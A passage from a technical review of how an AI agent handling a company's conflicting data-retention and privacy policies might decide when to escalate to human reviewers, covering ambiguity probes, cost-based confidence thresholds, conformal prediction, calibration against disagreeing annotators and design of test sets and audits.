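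In the main comparison, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.887 to above 0.999 across four models and three sets of questions. Semantic entropy's AUROC ranged from 0.445 to 0.619. The probe also takes little compute, because it reads the activations once, before the model answers.

These scores are probably inflated. One set of questions came from exams and a model rewrote the other to be vague, so the probe may partly detect the style of the rewriting. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) raise a similar concern in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* about another study that compared original questions with rewritten ones. In their tests on AmbigQA, where people wrote both the clear and the ambiguous questions, activations from a small Llama model gave an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.73, while scores based on the model's answers reached only about 0.54. The activations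 therefore seem to contain some information about ambiguity that the spread of answers doesn't, but much less than the medical results suggest.

Liu, Li and colleagues also used the probe to decide when to ask for clarification, and accuracy rose by an average of 9.5 percentage points. They simulated the user's reply by replacing the vague question with the original. Every question in this test was vague, so a system that always asked for clarification would have done at least as well on questions where the details helped. The result shows that clarification improves answers, but it doesn't show whether the probe avoids needless requests.

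The larger problem for Calder is that the probe was trained to treat missing details and vague wording as the same thing, so a high score would not show whether to check the database or ask for a ruling. The score might also be low in the genuine conflict, because each policy is clearly written and only the combination is a problem. Liu, Li and colleagues themselves warn that the probe responds to how a user phrases a question and cannot detect whether the facts behind it are complete.

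In *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026) detected ambiguity and also used it to correct a model's confidence. They computed a direction in the model's activations by subtracting the average for clear sentences from the average for ambiguous ones, using the sentence pairs from Liu, Wu and colleagues. When they shifted a model's activations in this direction, the model became more inclined to describe inputs as ambiguous. For example, it said that a question about the current Dalai Lama's birth was slightly ambiguous because several people have held the title, even though the question included the word "current".

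Nikas and colleagues then retrained models while discouraging changes outside these ambiguity directions. On AmbigQA, the calibration error of a large Llama model fell from 0.543 to 0.090. But ordinary retraining by a similar method lowered it to 0.127, and retraining with random directions to 0.136, so about nine-tenths of the improvement needed no information about ambiguity. They say the result does not prove they found a representation of ambiguity itself, since they did not compare it with representations of uncertainty or difficulty.

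### Predicting errors is a different task

Staliūnaitė and colleagues studied whether an estimate of ambiguity helps predict a model's mistakes. Their uncertainty scores, like those Tomov and colleagues tested, predicted errors well on clear questions but only weakly on ambiguous ones. Staliūnaitė's team therefore trained one error predictor for each kind of question and blended the two according to how ambiguous a question seemed.

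They measured success with the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 if a system withholds answers at random and 1 if it withholds all the wrong ones first. These are the results for Qwen3-14B, one of their five models.

| Questions | Uncertainty score | Without ambiguity estimate | With ambiguity estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | Semantic entropy | 0.421 | 0.513 |
| AmbigQA | Six scores combined | 0.555 | 0.571 |
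| TriviaQA | Semantic entropy | 0.641 | 0.759 |
| TriviaQA | Six scores combined | 0.787 | 0.795 |

The estimate improved semantic entropy considerably but added little once the predictor had all six scores. It often worked better than the true ambiguity labels, which the researchers say is because the estimate is graded and the labels are only yes or no. It may also have picked up other properties of a question, such as its difficulty. It detected ambiguity only modestly well, with an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.73 on AmbigQA and about 0.62 on TriviaQA.

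One of their examples shows why Calder should not use this kind of error prediction to trigger escalation. The question "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" has two acceptable answers, 256 for the total and 21 for the levels before the difficulty stops rising. The system predicted a 74% chance of error from semantic entropy alone, but almost zero once it included the ambiguity estimate, because either answer would count as right. That correction is sensible for trivia, but it would let the agent delete or keep the valve emails without asking anyone, because both readings are defensible.

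A third dataset, NCQA, comes closer to Calder's problem because it contains yes-or-no questions on which the evidence conflicts, such as "Were the Middle Ages the Dark Ages?" The scoring accepted both yes and no for the ambiguous questions, so every model got all of them right, and a perfect error trigger would have sent none of them to a human. Calder would have to escalate based on estimated ambiguity, and use error prediction only for cases that have one right answer. Ambiguity was hard to predict, however, with an AUROC between 0.61 and 0.65 on a test set of only 100 questions.

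## At what level of doubt should the agent escalate?

An agent with a confidence score still needs a threshold for escalating. The right threshold depends on how much harm an error would do compared with the burden of asking a human, and on which event the score gives the probability of. Most of the evidence comes from predictions of human decisions, comparisons of chatbot replies and instructions to robots. One study included moral dilemmas, in which values clash, but none of the experiments below used two conflicting written policies.

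### Deriving the threshold from costs

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju compare the expected cost of acting with the cost of asking. Suppose a review costs c, a wrong action costs a larger amount w, and a right action costs nothing. If the agent is right with probability p, acting costs (1 − p)w on average. Asking always costs c, so it is cheaper when c < (1 − p)w, which means when

p < 1 − c/w.

If a review takes £20 of legal time at Calder and a wrong action costs £80, the confidence threshold is 1 − 20/80, or 75%. At 70% confidence, acting costs £24 on average, more than the review, so the agent should escalate. At 80%, acting costs £16, so it should act. If errors cost ten times as much as a review, the threshold rises to 90%. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, credits Chow (1970) with showing that a rule of this kind is optimal.

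Calder may need a separate threshold for each action, because it can delete emails it wrongly kept but cannot recover emails it wrongly deleted. If wrongly deleting costs £200 and wrongly keeping costs £40, the thresholds are 90% for deleting and 50% for keeping. At 78% confidence, Calder should then ask before deleting the emails but could keep them without asking.

The formula works only if the agent's confidence is calibrated. If its confidence is always ten points too high, an agent that reports 75% is right 65% of the time, and acting costs £28 on average when asking would have cost £20. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected cost rises as this bias grows in either direction. They also assume that the company knows both costs, that the costs stay fixed, and that the human's answer is correct by definition.

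### Models have thresholds of their own

The same researchers tested when eight models escalate if nobody gives them a threshold, using five kinds of recorded human decisions. The models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether crowdworkers would call a comment toxic, which of two films a viewer would prefer, and whom a person would choose to have a self-driving car save in an accident. After each prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or escalate.

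Most prompts included a hint about the prediction's likely accuracy. For example, a prompt might mention that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. By comparing each model's responses to different hints, the researchers estimated the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time, which they call its implicit threshold. These estimates leave out the moral dilemmas.

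| Model | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% |

A value over 100% comes from extending a fitted line and means that the model would probably escalate more than half the time even if the accuracy given in the hint were 100%. Larger models didn't consistently escalate more or less than smaller ones. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gives an even lower figure for Gemma 3 27B, which tends to decline to answer only when its confidence is below 38.6%. The right threshold depends on how bad a wrong decision would be compared with an unnecessary escalation, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. But if Calder replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5-nano and changed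 nothing else, its legal team could receive far more cases.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also removed the hints and inferred each model's confidence in its own accuracy from how often it escalated. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). GPT-5-mini's inferred confidence averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but it was up to 38 points too low on loans and up to 27 points too high on toxic comments. These estimates are indirect because they assume that a model uses its own confidence the same way it uses a number in the prompt.

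### Can a prompt or training set the threshold?

The researchers then told two models that an error is four times as bad as escalating, which makes 75% confidence the best threshold. They counted how often each model made the better choice by that measure.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs in the prompt | 63.9% | 75.8% |
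| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Fine-tuning worked best. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that show how to take the accuracy from the hint, calculate the expected loss from acting and compare it with the loss from asking. The trained model then chose the option with the lower expected loss at least 98% of the time in every test with a hint, including tests on films, which were not in the training data.

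This result is less useful for Calder than it sounds. Without the hint, the model made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. When an error counted as four times as bad as escalating, it made the better choice only 48% to 68% of the time. Training had taught it the arithmetic, but not how to estimate p. Calder has no statistic about how often people accept a given reading of its policies, so it would still need a confidence score that drops in the right cases.

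A developer also can't assume that a model will follow a threshold in its prompt. Moon gave factual questions to 12 versions of small open models, with instructions to abstain unless their chance of being right exceeded a given level. Adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Larger models may do better, but a company whose agent escalates often should still check that the escalation rate changes when the threshold does.

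A safer design has ordinary software compare the score with the threshold, so raising the threshold never leads to fewer escalations. The software still needs scores calibrated on similar cases. When Moon calibrated scores on one set of trivia questions and applied a 75% threshold to another, the results were worse than if the models had declined every question.

### What the models did with moral dilemmas

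The moral dilemmas in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's appendix come closest to a conflict between rules. In one, a car can stay on course and kill two elderly pedestrians or swerve and kill three passengers. The six models tested escalated between 68% and 100% of the time, and the hints made little difference. The researchers conclude that the models recognised that such questions have no objectively correct answer. Even Qwen3.5-9B, which acted readily on other tasks, escalated about 70% of the dilemmas.

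One reason for caution is that content filters prevented the researchers from testing GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini, and GPT-5-mini had the lowest implicit threshold of all eight models. Some of the remaining models escalated heavily on every task. The test also had no easy cases for comparison, such as a car that could avoid everyone by braking. The models may therefore have escalated because people would die rather than because the choice was contested, and a dispute over forty emails about a valve would not give them that cue.

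The models were also poor at predicting what people chose, with an average accuracy of at most 71%. If an error is counted as four times as bad as a review, a model should escalate when its chance of being right is below 75%. The models' low accuracy was therefore enough to justify frequent escalation. The result doesn't show that a model would escalate a contested case if it could confidently predict the usual answer.

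### What does it mean for the agent to be right?

Suppose 60% of Calder's qualified reviewers would delete the valve emails and 40% would keep them. If "right" means agreeing with the majority, an agent that knows about this split can be almost 100% confident in deletion. If it means agreeing with whichever reviewer gets the case, the agent can be at most 60% confident. Both confidence levels are well calibrated, but with a threshold of 75%, the agent deletes the emails under the first definition and escalates under the second.

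The 60% limit applies only if the agent doesn't know who will review the case. If the head of compliance decides every such case and nearly always chooses deletion, the agent could predict the ruling with 95% confidence, even though the reviewers as a group would still be split.

The threshold also has to be above 60% for the agent to escalate a case that splits reviewers 60 to 40, so an error must cost more than 2.5 times as much as a review. With a threshold of 50% or lower, the agent would never escalate a split between two readings, because at least half the reviewers always favor one of them.

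Developers usually calibrate confidence against majority labels, which can hide disagreement among annotators. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with artificial data. In one group of examples, 70% of annotators would choose one label and 30% another, so the majority label is always the same. The researchers used temperature scaling, described earlier, to fit a model's confidence to the majority labels. The model's calibration error against those labels fell from 3.25% to 1.11%, but its error against individual annotators' labels rose from 6.26% to 9.64%. A developer who checked only the majority labels would have thought the model had improved.

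Calder can avoid this by calibrating against individual judgments. In tests on images and pairs of sentences, Tao and colleagues found that calibrating with one randomly chosen annotation per example worked as well as using the full spread of annotators' opinions. Calder could send each calibration case to one randomly chosen reviewer instead of asking a committee to vote. This would correct the average level of the agent's confidence, but it would not correct how the agent ranks cases from clear to contested.

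### A guarantee of agreement with people

In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) choose a confidence threshold that comes with a statistical guarantee. Their models judge which of two summaries or chatbot replies people would prefer. The user sets a target, such as 90% agreement with people in the cases the models decide.

The method starts with cases that people have already judged, 500 of them in the main experiments. It first tests a very strict confidence threshold, such as 0.999, and counts how often the model's verdicts that meet it differ from the human ones. It then calculates an upper limit on the true rate of disagreement, to allow for chance. Suppose 200 cases meet the threshold and the model's verdict differs from the human one in ten of them. The observed rate is 5%, and the upper limit, at 90% certainty, is about 7.6%. That is below the 10% allowed, so the method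 tests a lower threshold. It continues until the upper limit exceeds the allowed rate, then keeps the previous threshold.

In a test on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, the system met its target of 85% agreement in 91% of 1,000 random divisions of the data. It decided about 63% of the cases. When a cheap model's confidence was too low, the system passed the case to a stronger model, not to a person. If the strongest model's confidence was also too low, the system left the case undecided.

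Human annotators tended to disagree more on the undecided cases. On average, about 82% of them sided with the majority, compared with 90% in the cases that the system decided. This is some of the better evidence that a confidence score can reflect human disagreement, although the difference is modest and the evidence concerns preferences between replies.

The confidence score comes from prompting a model with examples of different annotators' preferences and averaging its answers. On one dataset, this raised GPT-4-turbo's AUROC to 0.723, from 0.642 with plain answer probability. When Jung and colleagues gave the examples random labels, the AUROC was still 0.705, so most of the gain on that dataset came from varying the prompt rather than from imitating particular people. This is another reason to check simulated readers against real ones.

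Calder thinks the main weakness is what the guarantee counts as agreement. If several people have judged a case, Jung and colleagues use the majority's verdict as the human answer. The system could decide every 60-to-40 case in favour of the majority and still meet its target. The guarantee also covers only the average across all cases. If an agent decided 1,000 cases, 50 of them genuine conflicts, it could disagree with the majority on all 50 and still have 95% agreement by matching the majority on the rest.

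### Asking for help when several options remain

Another approach is to ask a human whenever more than one answer remains plausible. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a system that does this. It uses conformal prediction, which turns a model's scores into a set of answers that has a chosen probability of containing the correct one.

In KnowNo's main example, a person tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. A language model lists possible actions and gives a score of 0.44 to using the plastic bowl, 0.41 to using the metal bowl, and much less to the others. KnowNo keeps every action that scores at least 0.21. The robot acts if only one action remains, but here two do, so it asks which bowl the person means.

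The cut-off comes from earlier tasks with known answers. Suppose there are 99 such tasks and the target is 85%. The developer ranks the probabilities the model gave the correct answers, from highest to lowest, and uses the 85th as the cut-off. If a new task comes from the same source, its correct answer will be in the set of answers at or above the cut-off at least 85% of the time. This holds even if the model's confidence is poorly calibrated, because a worse model has a lower cut-off, which leads to more requests for help. In a kitchen test with an 85% target, KnowNo chose a correct plan 87% of the time and asked for help in 67% of trials. Without help, the robot's plan was correct in 62% of trials.

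The guarantees in *Trust or Escalate* and KnowNo depend on assumptions that conflicts between rules may not satisfy.

| Assumption | Guarantee | Do genuine conflicts satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration cases resemble future cases | Both | Only until a ruling or new policy changes the answers |
| Each case has a known correct answer | Both | No, unless the majority view counts as correct |
| The human always answers correctly | KnowNo | Yes, if that person has authority to decide |

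Using the majority view as the correct answer weakens conformal prediction too. Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, studied the diagnosis of skin conditions, on which doctors often disagree. They calibrated prediction sets on majority labels to cover 72% of cases, but coverage fell short by an average of 10% when they checked the sets against individual doctors' opinions.

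Ren and colleagues extend their guarantee to tasks with several acceptable answers. If a person wants a soda and there is a Coke and a Sprite, the set needs to contain only one of them, and the robot can fetch it without asking. This extension is worse for Calder because the agent could then act on a genuine conflict without asking, as with the Pac-Man question earlier.

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, calibrate their sets of options to include every suitable one, so that the robot asks instead of guessing what the user wants. If one action remains in the set, the robot performs it. If several remain, it treats the request as unclear and asks the user. If only "none of the above" remains, it treats the task as one it cannot do and asks a person to step in and demonstrate.

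Calder could adapt this by collecting known conflicts, marking both readings of each as suitable, and calibrating the cut-off on those cases alone. For a 90% target, both readings would stay in the set in at least 90% of similar conflicts, and the agent would escalate those conflicts. But the cut-off might have to be very low. If the agent often gives retention only 3% in genuine conflicts, a cut-off near 3% would also leave two readings in many settled cases, and the agent would escalate those too. None of these researchers tried the method on written policies.

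Even then, the size of the set would not show why the agent is unsure. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, a user asks a robot to put a block in the hole on the side of their dominant hand. The user knows which hand that is, so the robot can ask them for the missing fact. But a Calder customer cannot resolve a clash between Calder's policies by supplying a fact.

### How many escalations would be genuine?

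Genuine conflicts are probably much rarer than apparent ones, which limits how useful even a good trigger can be. Suppose Calder's agent meets 1,000 apparent conflicts in a year, of which 50 are genuine, and the trigger flags 80% of the genuine conflicts and 10% of the other 950.

| | Escalated | Not escalated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine conflict | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Other cases | 95 | 855 | 950 |
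| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 escalations, or 30%, are genuine, though this is six times the rate Calder would get by picking cases at random. Reducing false alarms would help the reviewers more than catching more conflicts. If the trigger still caught 40 conflicts but wrongly flagged only 2% of the other cases, 68% of the 59 escalations would be genuine. If it instead caught all 50 conflicts but still flagged 10% of the other cases, only 34% would be genuine. Some of the false alarms probably involve a missing fact, so checking the contract database first could remove them with little effort.

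Escalating a case is worthwhile when the expected cost of missing a conflict is greater than the cost of a human review. If q is the probability that the case is a genuine conflict, w is the cost of missing one, and c is the cost of a review, then qw must be greater than c, so q must be above c/w. If missing a conflict costs four times as much as a review, q must be above 25%. The flagged cases, at 30%, meet this threshold, while the others, at about 1%, do not. If missing a conflict costs only three times as much, q must be above 33% and the trigger is not worth using.

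This version of the formula suits Calder better than the original, because q doesn't depend on whether the agent's answer would match the reviewer's. But it requires an estimate of how likely a conflict is, and the agent's confidence in its own reading doesn't measure that.

### Should some conflicts go to a human whatever the agent's confidence?

The agent may be 95% sure that the head of compliance would delete the emails and still have no authority to choose between the two policies, just as an assistant who can predict a manager's decisions almost perfectly isn't entitled to sign for the manager. If the agent acts anyway, nobody responsible for the policies has made the choice, and the company may struggle to defend that choice if the customer complains.

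The cost formula can include this objection. Suppose that deciding without authority costs a, even if the agent chooses what the human would have chosen. Acting then costs (1 − p)w + a, and the agent should ask when

p < 1 − (c − a)/w.

With a review at £20 and an error at £80, the agent needed to be 75% confident to act without asking. If a, the cost of acting without authority, is £10, the threshold rises to 87.5%. If a is £20, it reaches 100%, and the agent should ask however confident it is. The case for always escalating therefore assumes that acting without authority costs at least as much as a review. That is plausible if the agent would be setting company policy or destroying evidence, but much less so for a minor matter that the company has expressly left to the agent.

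The opposing argument is that reviewing every apparent conflict takes too much of reviewers' time. If each review takes 15 minutes, reviewing all 1,000 takes 250 hours, while reviewing only the 135 flagged ones takes about 34. The other 865 reviews would take 216 hours and find ten more conflicts, or nearly 22 hours for each. Reviewers tired from easy cases might also miss some of those ten.

Calder could automatically send only the high-stakes cases to a human and use the trigger for the rest. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 cases are high-stakes, and genuine conflicts are as common among them as among the others. This approach would take about 222 reviews and miss nine conflicts, none of them high-stakes. The trigger alone would take 135 reviews and miss ten, one of them high-stakes on average. Catching that one would take about 87 extra reviews. This is reasonable if missing the conflict could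 cause Calder to lose a lawsuit, or if the agent has no authority over such cases, but not if the worst outcome is a short apology.

Software should identify high-stakes cases from facts it can check, such as an open legal claim, the type of record or the amount of money involved. If the agent decides which cases are high-stakes, misreading a case can also keep it from reaching a reviewer. The definition of high-stakes has to be narrow enough to leave out routine deletions.

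Holding a case may be less harmful or disruptive than either acting or asking for an urgent ruling. Calder usually has a month to answer a deletion request, so the agent can leave the emails in place, tell the customer that the company is considering her request, and queue the case for the head of compliance. The company can still delete the emails later.

One ruling may settle several similar cases in that queue. Suppose the head of compliance spends an hour deciding what happens to correspondence after a service contract ends, and the ruling settles 20 requests. That is three minutes per request. A formula that counts the whole hour against the first request overstates the time spent per request and ignores the harm of repeating a mistake in the other 19. For the first conflict of a new kind, the confidence below which the agent escalates should therefore be higher than the formula gives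 for a single case.

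## How can an escalation trigger be tested before it is used?

Before Calder lets its agent act on a confidence score, it can run the trigger on cases people have already examined and count the errors. When those people disagree, it is hard to decide what counts as an error. The evidence below comes from sentence pairs, ratings of text, betting contracts and technical standards. Most of it concerns a single text that readers can interpret in more than one way, and none of it tests a trigger on two conflicting policies.

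### Why the majority's answer makes a poor answer key

The usual test marks the agent's answer right or wrong against the majority's verdict. If 60% of reviewers favor deleting the valve emails, as in the earlier example, an agent that reports 60% confidence in deletion matches the split exactly. But over many such cases, the test marks its answer right every time, and so rates its confidence as 40 points too low.

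Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, propose three measures that use all the reviewers' answers:

- The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the shares of people who chose each answer.
- The entropy gap is the model's entropy minus the entropy of the people's answers, so a negative gap means that the model is more decisive than they are.
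- The ranking score is the share of cases in which the model puts the answers in the same order as people do.

The researchers tested these on sentence pairs on which earlier annotators had been closely divided. For each pair, a hundred people judged whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The researchers then compared RoBERTa, an older language model trained for this task, with a hypothetical "oracle" that gives each answer a probability equal to the share of people who chose it.

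| | RoBERTa | RoBERTa after temperature scaling | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error against the majority | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Average distance from the human split | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Average size of the entropy gap | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Ranking score | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1 |

The oracle has the worst calibration error because its top answer always matches the majority's, while its confidence averages only 75%. Temperature scaling nearly removed RoBERTa's calibration error but brought its probabilities only slightly closer to the human split. After scaling, fewer cases had very large errors, but the model also matched the human split almost perfectly in fewer cases.

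The entropy gap is probably the most useful of the three measures for a trigger. If six of ten reviewers would delete the emails and the agent gives deletion 0.95, the ranking is correct, the distance is 0.35 and the entropy gap is −0.68. An agent that gives deletion 0.4 ranks the options wrongly, but its entropy gap is zero, and it would escalate when it should.

These measures need many reviewers per case. If readers as a whole are evenly split, ten of them will still divide eight to two or more unevenly about 11% of the time, and an agent that reports the true split will be about 0.12 away from theirs on average. Baan and colleagues allowed for this by drawing 20 of the 100 votes at random and measuring how far their split was from that of the full 100. Calder could similarly ask a second group of reviewers and compare the agent's distance from the first group's split with the second group's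 distance from it.

### Ask reviewers which answers they would accept

Counting every vote still loses information if each reviewer has to pick one answer. Eight votes for deletion and two for retention could come from ten reviewers who are sure of their answers, or from ten who think either action is defensible.

In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study this problem in models that rate text in place of people. They recommend asking for a "response set", meaning every answer the rater considers reasonable. For each answer, they compare the share of people who accept it with the share of the model's repeated responses that accept it. The model's error is the sum of the squared differences. If all ten of Calder's reviewers accept both actions, the human shares are 1 and 1, and an agent that always accepts both has an error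 of zero. If eight reviewers accept only one action and two accept only the other, the human shares are 0.8 and 0.2, and the same agent's error is 0.2² + 0.8², or 0.68.

The researchers used 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models to test how well each measure works for choosing a model for later work, such as filtering out unsuitable text. Models chosen using measures based on a single forced choice performed up to 31% worse than those chosen using response sets.

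That result depends partly on an assumption about how often people would also have accepted the answer they didn't pick. The human data contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues tried different rates. When they assumed low rates, the best forced-choice measure did almost as well as theirs. They also found that collecting both forced choices and response sets for 100 items was nearly as good as collecting response sets for every item, which makes the method affordable for a company like Calder.

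### A test set with four kinds of case

A trigger can fail in several ways, and a test set needs cases that expose each of them.

| Kind of case | Example | Right next step | Failure it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | A customer asks Calder to delete her address from a marketing list, and only the privacy policy applies | Delete it | Needless escalation of routine work |
| Vague but settled by another clause | One policy says to keep correspondence "as long as appropriate", and a schedule says that this period ends when the customer asks for deletion | Apply the schedule | A reaction to vague words, or a failure to find the schedule |
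| Missing a fact | The answer depends on whether the service contract has ended | Check the database | A guess about the contract, or a needless request for a ruling |
| Genuine conflict | No clause ranks the retention and privacy policies | Ask for a ruling | A decision that nobody authorised |

Calder should build each family of cases from one conflict, changing a single clause or fact at a time. If the clear cases were all about marketing and the conflicts all about old emails, a trigger could pass the test by detecting the subject rather than the conflict. The settled cases should also call for retention about as often as deletion. If most called for deletion, an agent that habitually favours deletion would appear to have read the clause.

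A single accuracy figure would be misleading. With 50 cases of each of the four kinds, an agent that never asks for a ruling makes the right decision about escalation in 150 of 200 cases, or 75%. Calder should report the escalation rate for each kind and an AUROC (the chance that the trigger's score ranks a conflict above another case) for conflicts against each of the other three kinds. An AUROC of 0.95 against clear cases and 0.55 against cases with a missing fact would show that the score detects doubt but barely distinguishes doubt caused by a conflict from doubt caused by a missing fact.

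Fifty conflicts give only a rough estimate of how often the trigger catches a conflict. If it catches 45, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%. Calder should also choose its threshold using other cases, since a threshold tuned on the test set will look better there than it does in use. Conflicts will be much rarer in daily work than in the test, so Calder has to work out the share of escalations that are genuine from how often conflicts occur in daily work, as in the earlier calculation.

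### How reviewers should label the cases

Each reviewer should work alone, with all the relevant policies and records, and without seeing the agent's answer. Calder could ask four questions about each case:

1. Is a fact or document missing, and if so, which one?
2. Which actions could a careful reader defend under the policies?
3. Do the policies deliberately leave the choice to staff?
4. Which action would you choose?

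The question about leaving the choice to staff is included because a permitted choice can look like a conflict. Dang, Tan and colleagues (2026) had models search 5G mobile network standards for places where the text doesn't determine what equipment must do (*Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?*). GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 reported 530 problems when given no prescribed method, and 244 of them were genuine. In 89 of the others, the standard deliberately left the matter to the network operator, and in 30 it referred to another document.

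After answering, Calder's reviewers should see the clauses their colleagues relied on and answer again, because one of them may have found a schedule that settles the matter and that the others missed. They shouldn't have to agree. If they still disagree, or if most think that both actions are defensible and that the policies don't leave the choice to staff, the case is a genuine conflict. This label should replace the one the case's writer intended, and Calder should keep the individual answers so that it can calculate the measures above.

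High agreement between reviewers can be misleading when nearly all the cases are of one kind. Dang and colleagues asked two experts to check 157 problems reported by their system, which guides a model through a series of narrower questions. The experts gave the same verdict on 147, or 94%. But each accepted nearly every report, so they would have agreed on about 91% by chance, which gives a kappa of only 0.26. The experts may still be excellent judges, but there were too few false reports to tell. A test set with all four kinds of case can measure how well they judge.

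### Checking the labels against disputes and behaviour

Reviewers know they are being tested, so it is useful to check whether measured ambiguity also predicts trouble in practice. Hall and Paschal (2026) did this in *Can AI Fix Bad Rules?* with prediction markets, where people bet on events and a written rule determines who wins. In one market, people bet on whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit before July 2025. He appeared in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, and traders disagreed about whether that counted as a suit.

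Dong and colleagues collected 10,000 such rules from two markets, Kalshi and Polymarket. GPT-4.1 scored each rule from 0 to 3 on ten possible flaws, such as failing to name the source that would settle the bet. The researchers then trained a separate statistical model to predict disputes from the ten scores. It had an AUROC of roughly 0.75, meaning that it could pick the disputed contract from a pair of unseen contracts, one disputed and one not, about three times in four. Contracts with the worst grade were 3.4 times as likely to end in a dispute as those with the best.

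Hall and Paschal point out that GPT-4.1 may have remembered some of the disputes, and that events that are hard to judge may also be hard to write rules for. They plan to repeat the test on contracts that haven't been decided.

*Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) reports a much worse result on Polymarket. Wen and colleagues showed four models the rules of 1,098 contracts, half of which were later disputed, and asked which would be disputed. Accuracy ranged from 40% to 57%, against 50% for guessing. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, identified only 34% of the disputed contracts. They conclude that disputes arise mostly from events and conflicting reports, not from the wording of the rules.

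The methods differ enough to explain much of the gap. Hall and Paschal used past disputes to estimate how much each flaw matters, while Wen and colleagues showed a model 12 examples and asked it for a verdict. Hall and Paschal also left out disputes that the market had dismissed as premature. Direct questions about ambiguity worked poorly for Dong and colleagues too. If Calder wants to predict which clauses will cause trouble, scoring specific flaws and comparing the scores with past complaints looks more promising than asking a model for an overall judgment.

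Wen and colleagues also had five models with web search decide 259 disputed contracts, three times each. Qwen Max gave the same answer all three times for 96% of the contracts, so a trigger that escalated whenever its answers differed would have sent only 4% to a human. Many of the contracts may have had a fairly clear answer, since Qwen Max matched the market's final decision in 89% of them. Even so, the result fits the earlier evidence that a model can answer consistently where people disagree.

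Dang and colleagues checked for ambiguity in another way, by comparing two independently written programs, OpenAirInterface and srsRAN, that implement the same 5G standards. Each team had to decide what the text required, and its program's behaviour shows what it decided. The researchers turned the reported problems into tests and found 60 cases in which the programs behaved differently. In one, the network sends a base station a command to end several of a phone's data sessions, but one of those sessions no longer exists. One program ends the other sessions in the command, while the other program disconnects the phone completely.

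This is strong evidence that those passages allow different readings in practice, although some differences could be programming mistakes. The researchers tested only passages that their system had flagged, so the result doesn't show how often the programs differ where the text is clear. The system also examines one document at a time, so it can't yet find problems that arise between documents, such as Calder's conflict.

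Calder could run a similar check on its own past decisions. If two branch offices have handled deletion requests for years without consulting each other, Calder can look for matching requests that one office granted and the other refused. A reviewer would then have to find out whether the offices read the policies differently or one of them overlooked a clause.

### When to repeat the test

A trigger that passes with one model may fail with its successor. In Wen and colleagues' test, which ran each disputed contract three times, escalating whenever the answers differed would have flagged 36% of the contracts with GPT-4o and 14% with a version of GPT-4o designed for web search. The web-search version was more consistent but less accurate, matching the market's decision in 71% of cases, compared with 78% for GPT-4o.

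Models also differ in how they handle cases where two answers seem reasonable. In one of Guerdan and colleagues' tasks, models judged whether a summary was fluent. When a model had to choose one answer and chose "no", the estimated chance that it would also have accepted "yes" ranged from 10% to 53% across models. Changing the agent's model could therefore change how often it gives one answer without showing that another is also defensible.

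Changing the prompt can have similar effects, as the insurance disputes showed. Hall and Paschal found that GPT-4.1 graded some contracts too leniently until they told it to judge each contract by the weakest source its rule allowed. When they listed specific institutions as examples, the model relied on the list and didn't recognise comparable institutions in other fields.

If the policies change, the labels may be wrong even though the model is the same. A ruling can settle genuine conflicts, and a new exception can create others. Reviewers should relabel every case that the change affects before anyone reruns the test.

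Calder should run the old and new versions on the same cases and look at those where their results differ. Suppose the old version catches 45 of 50 conflicts and the new one catches 40, missing seven that the old one caught and catching two that the old one missed. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 18% of the time, so Calder would need to test more conflicts to be sure that the new version is worse. It should also run each version several times, because a single run may give an unusually good or bad result. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) documents how inconsistent model judges can be from one run to the next.

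### Why the audit must include cases the agent kept

As a last check before launch, Calder could try the trigger on past requests and have people review a sample of the results. If they review only escalated cases, they will learn how many escalations were needless but not how many conflicts the trigger missed. In the earlier example, they could find the 40 genuine conflicts among the 135 escalated cases, but not the ten among the 865 that the agent handled itself.

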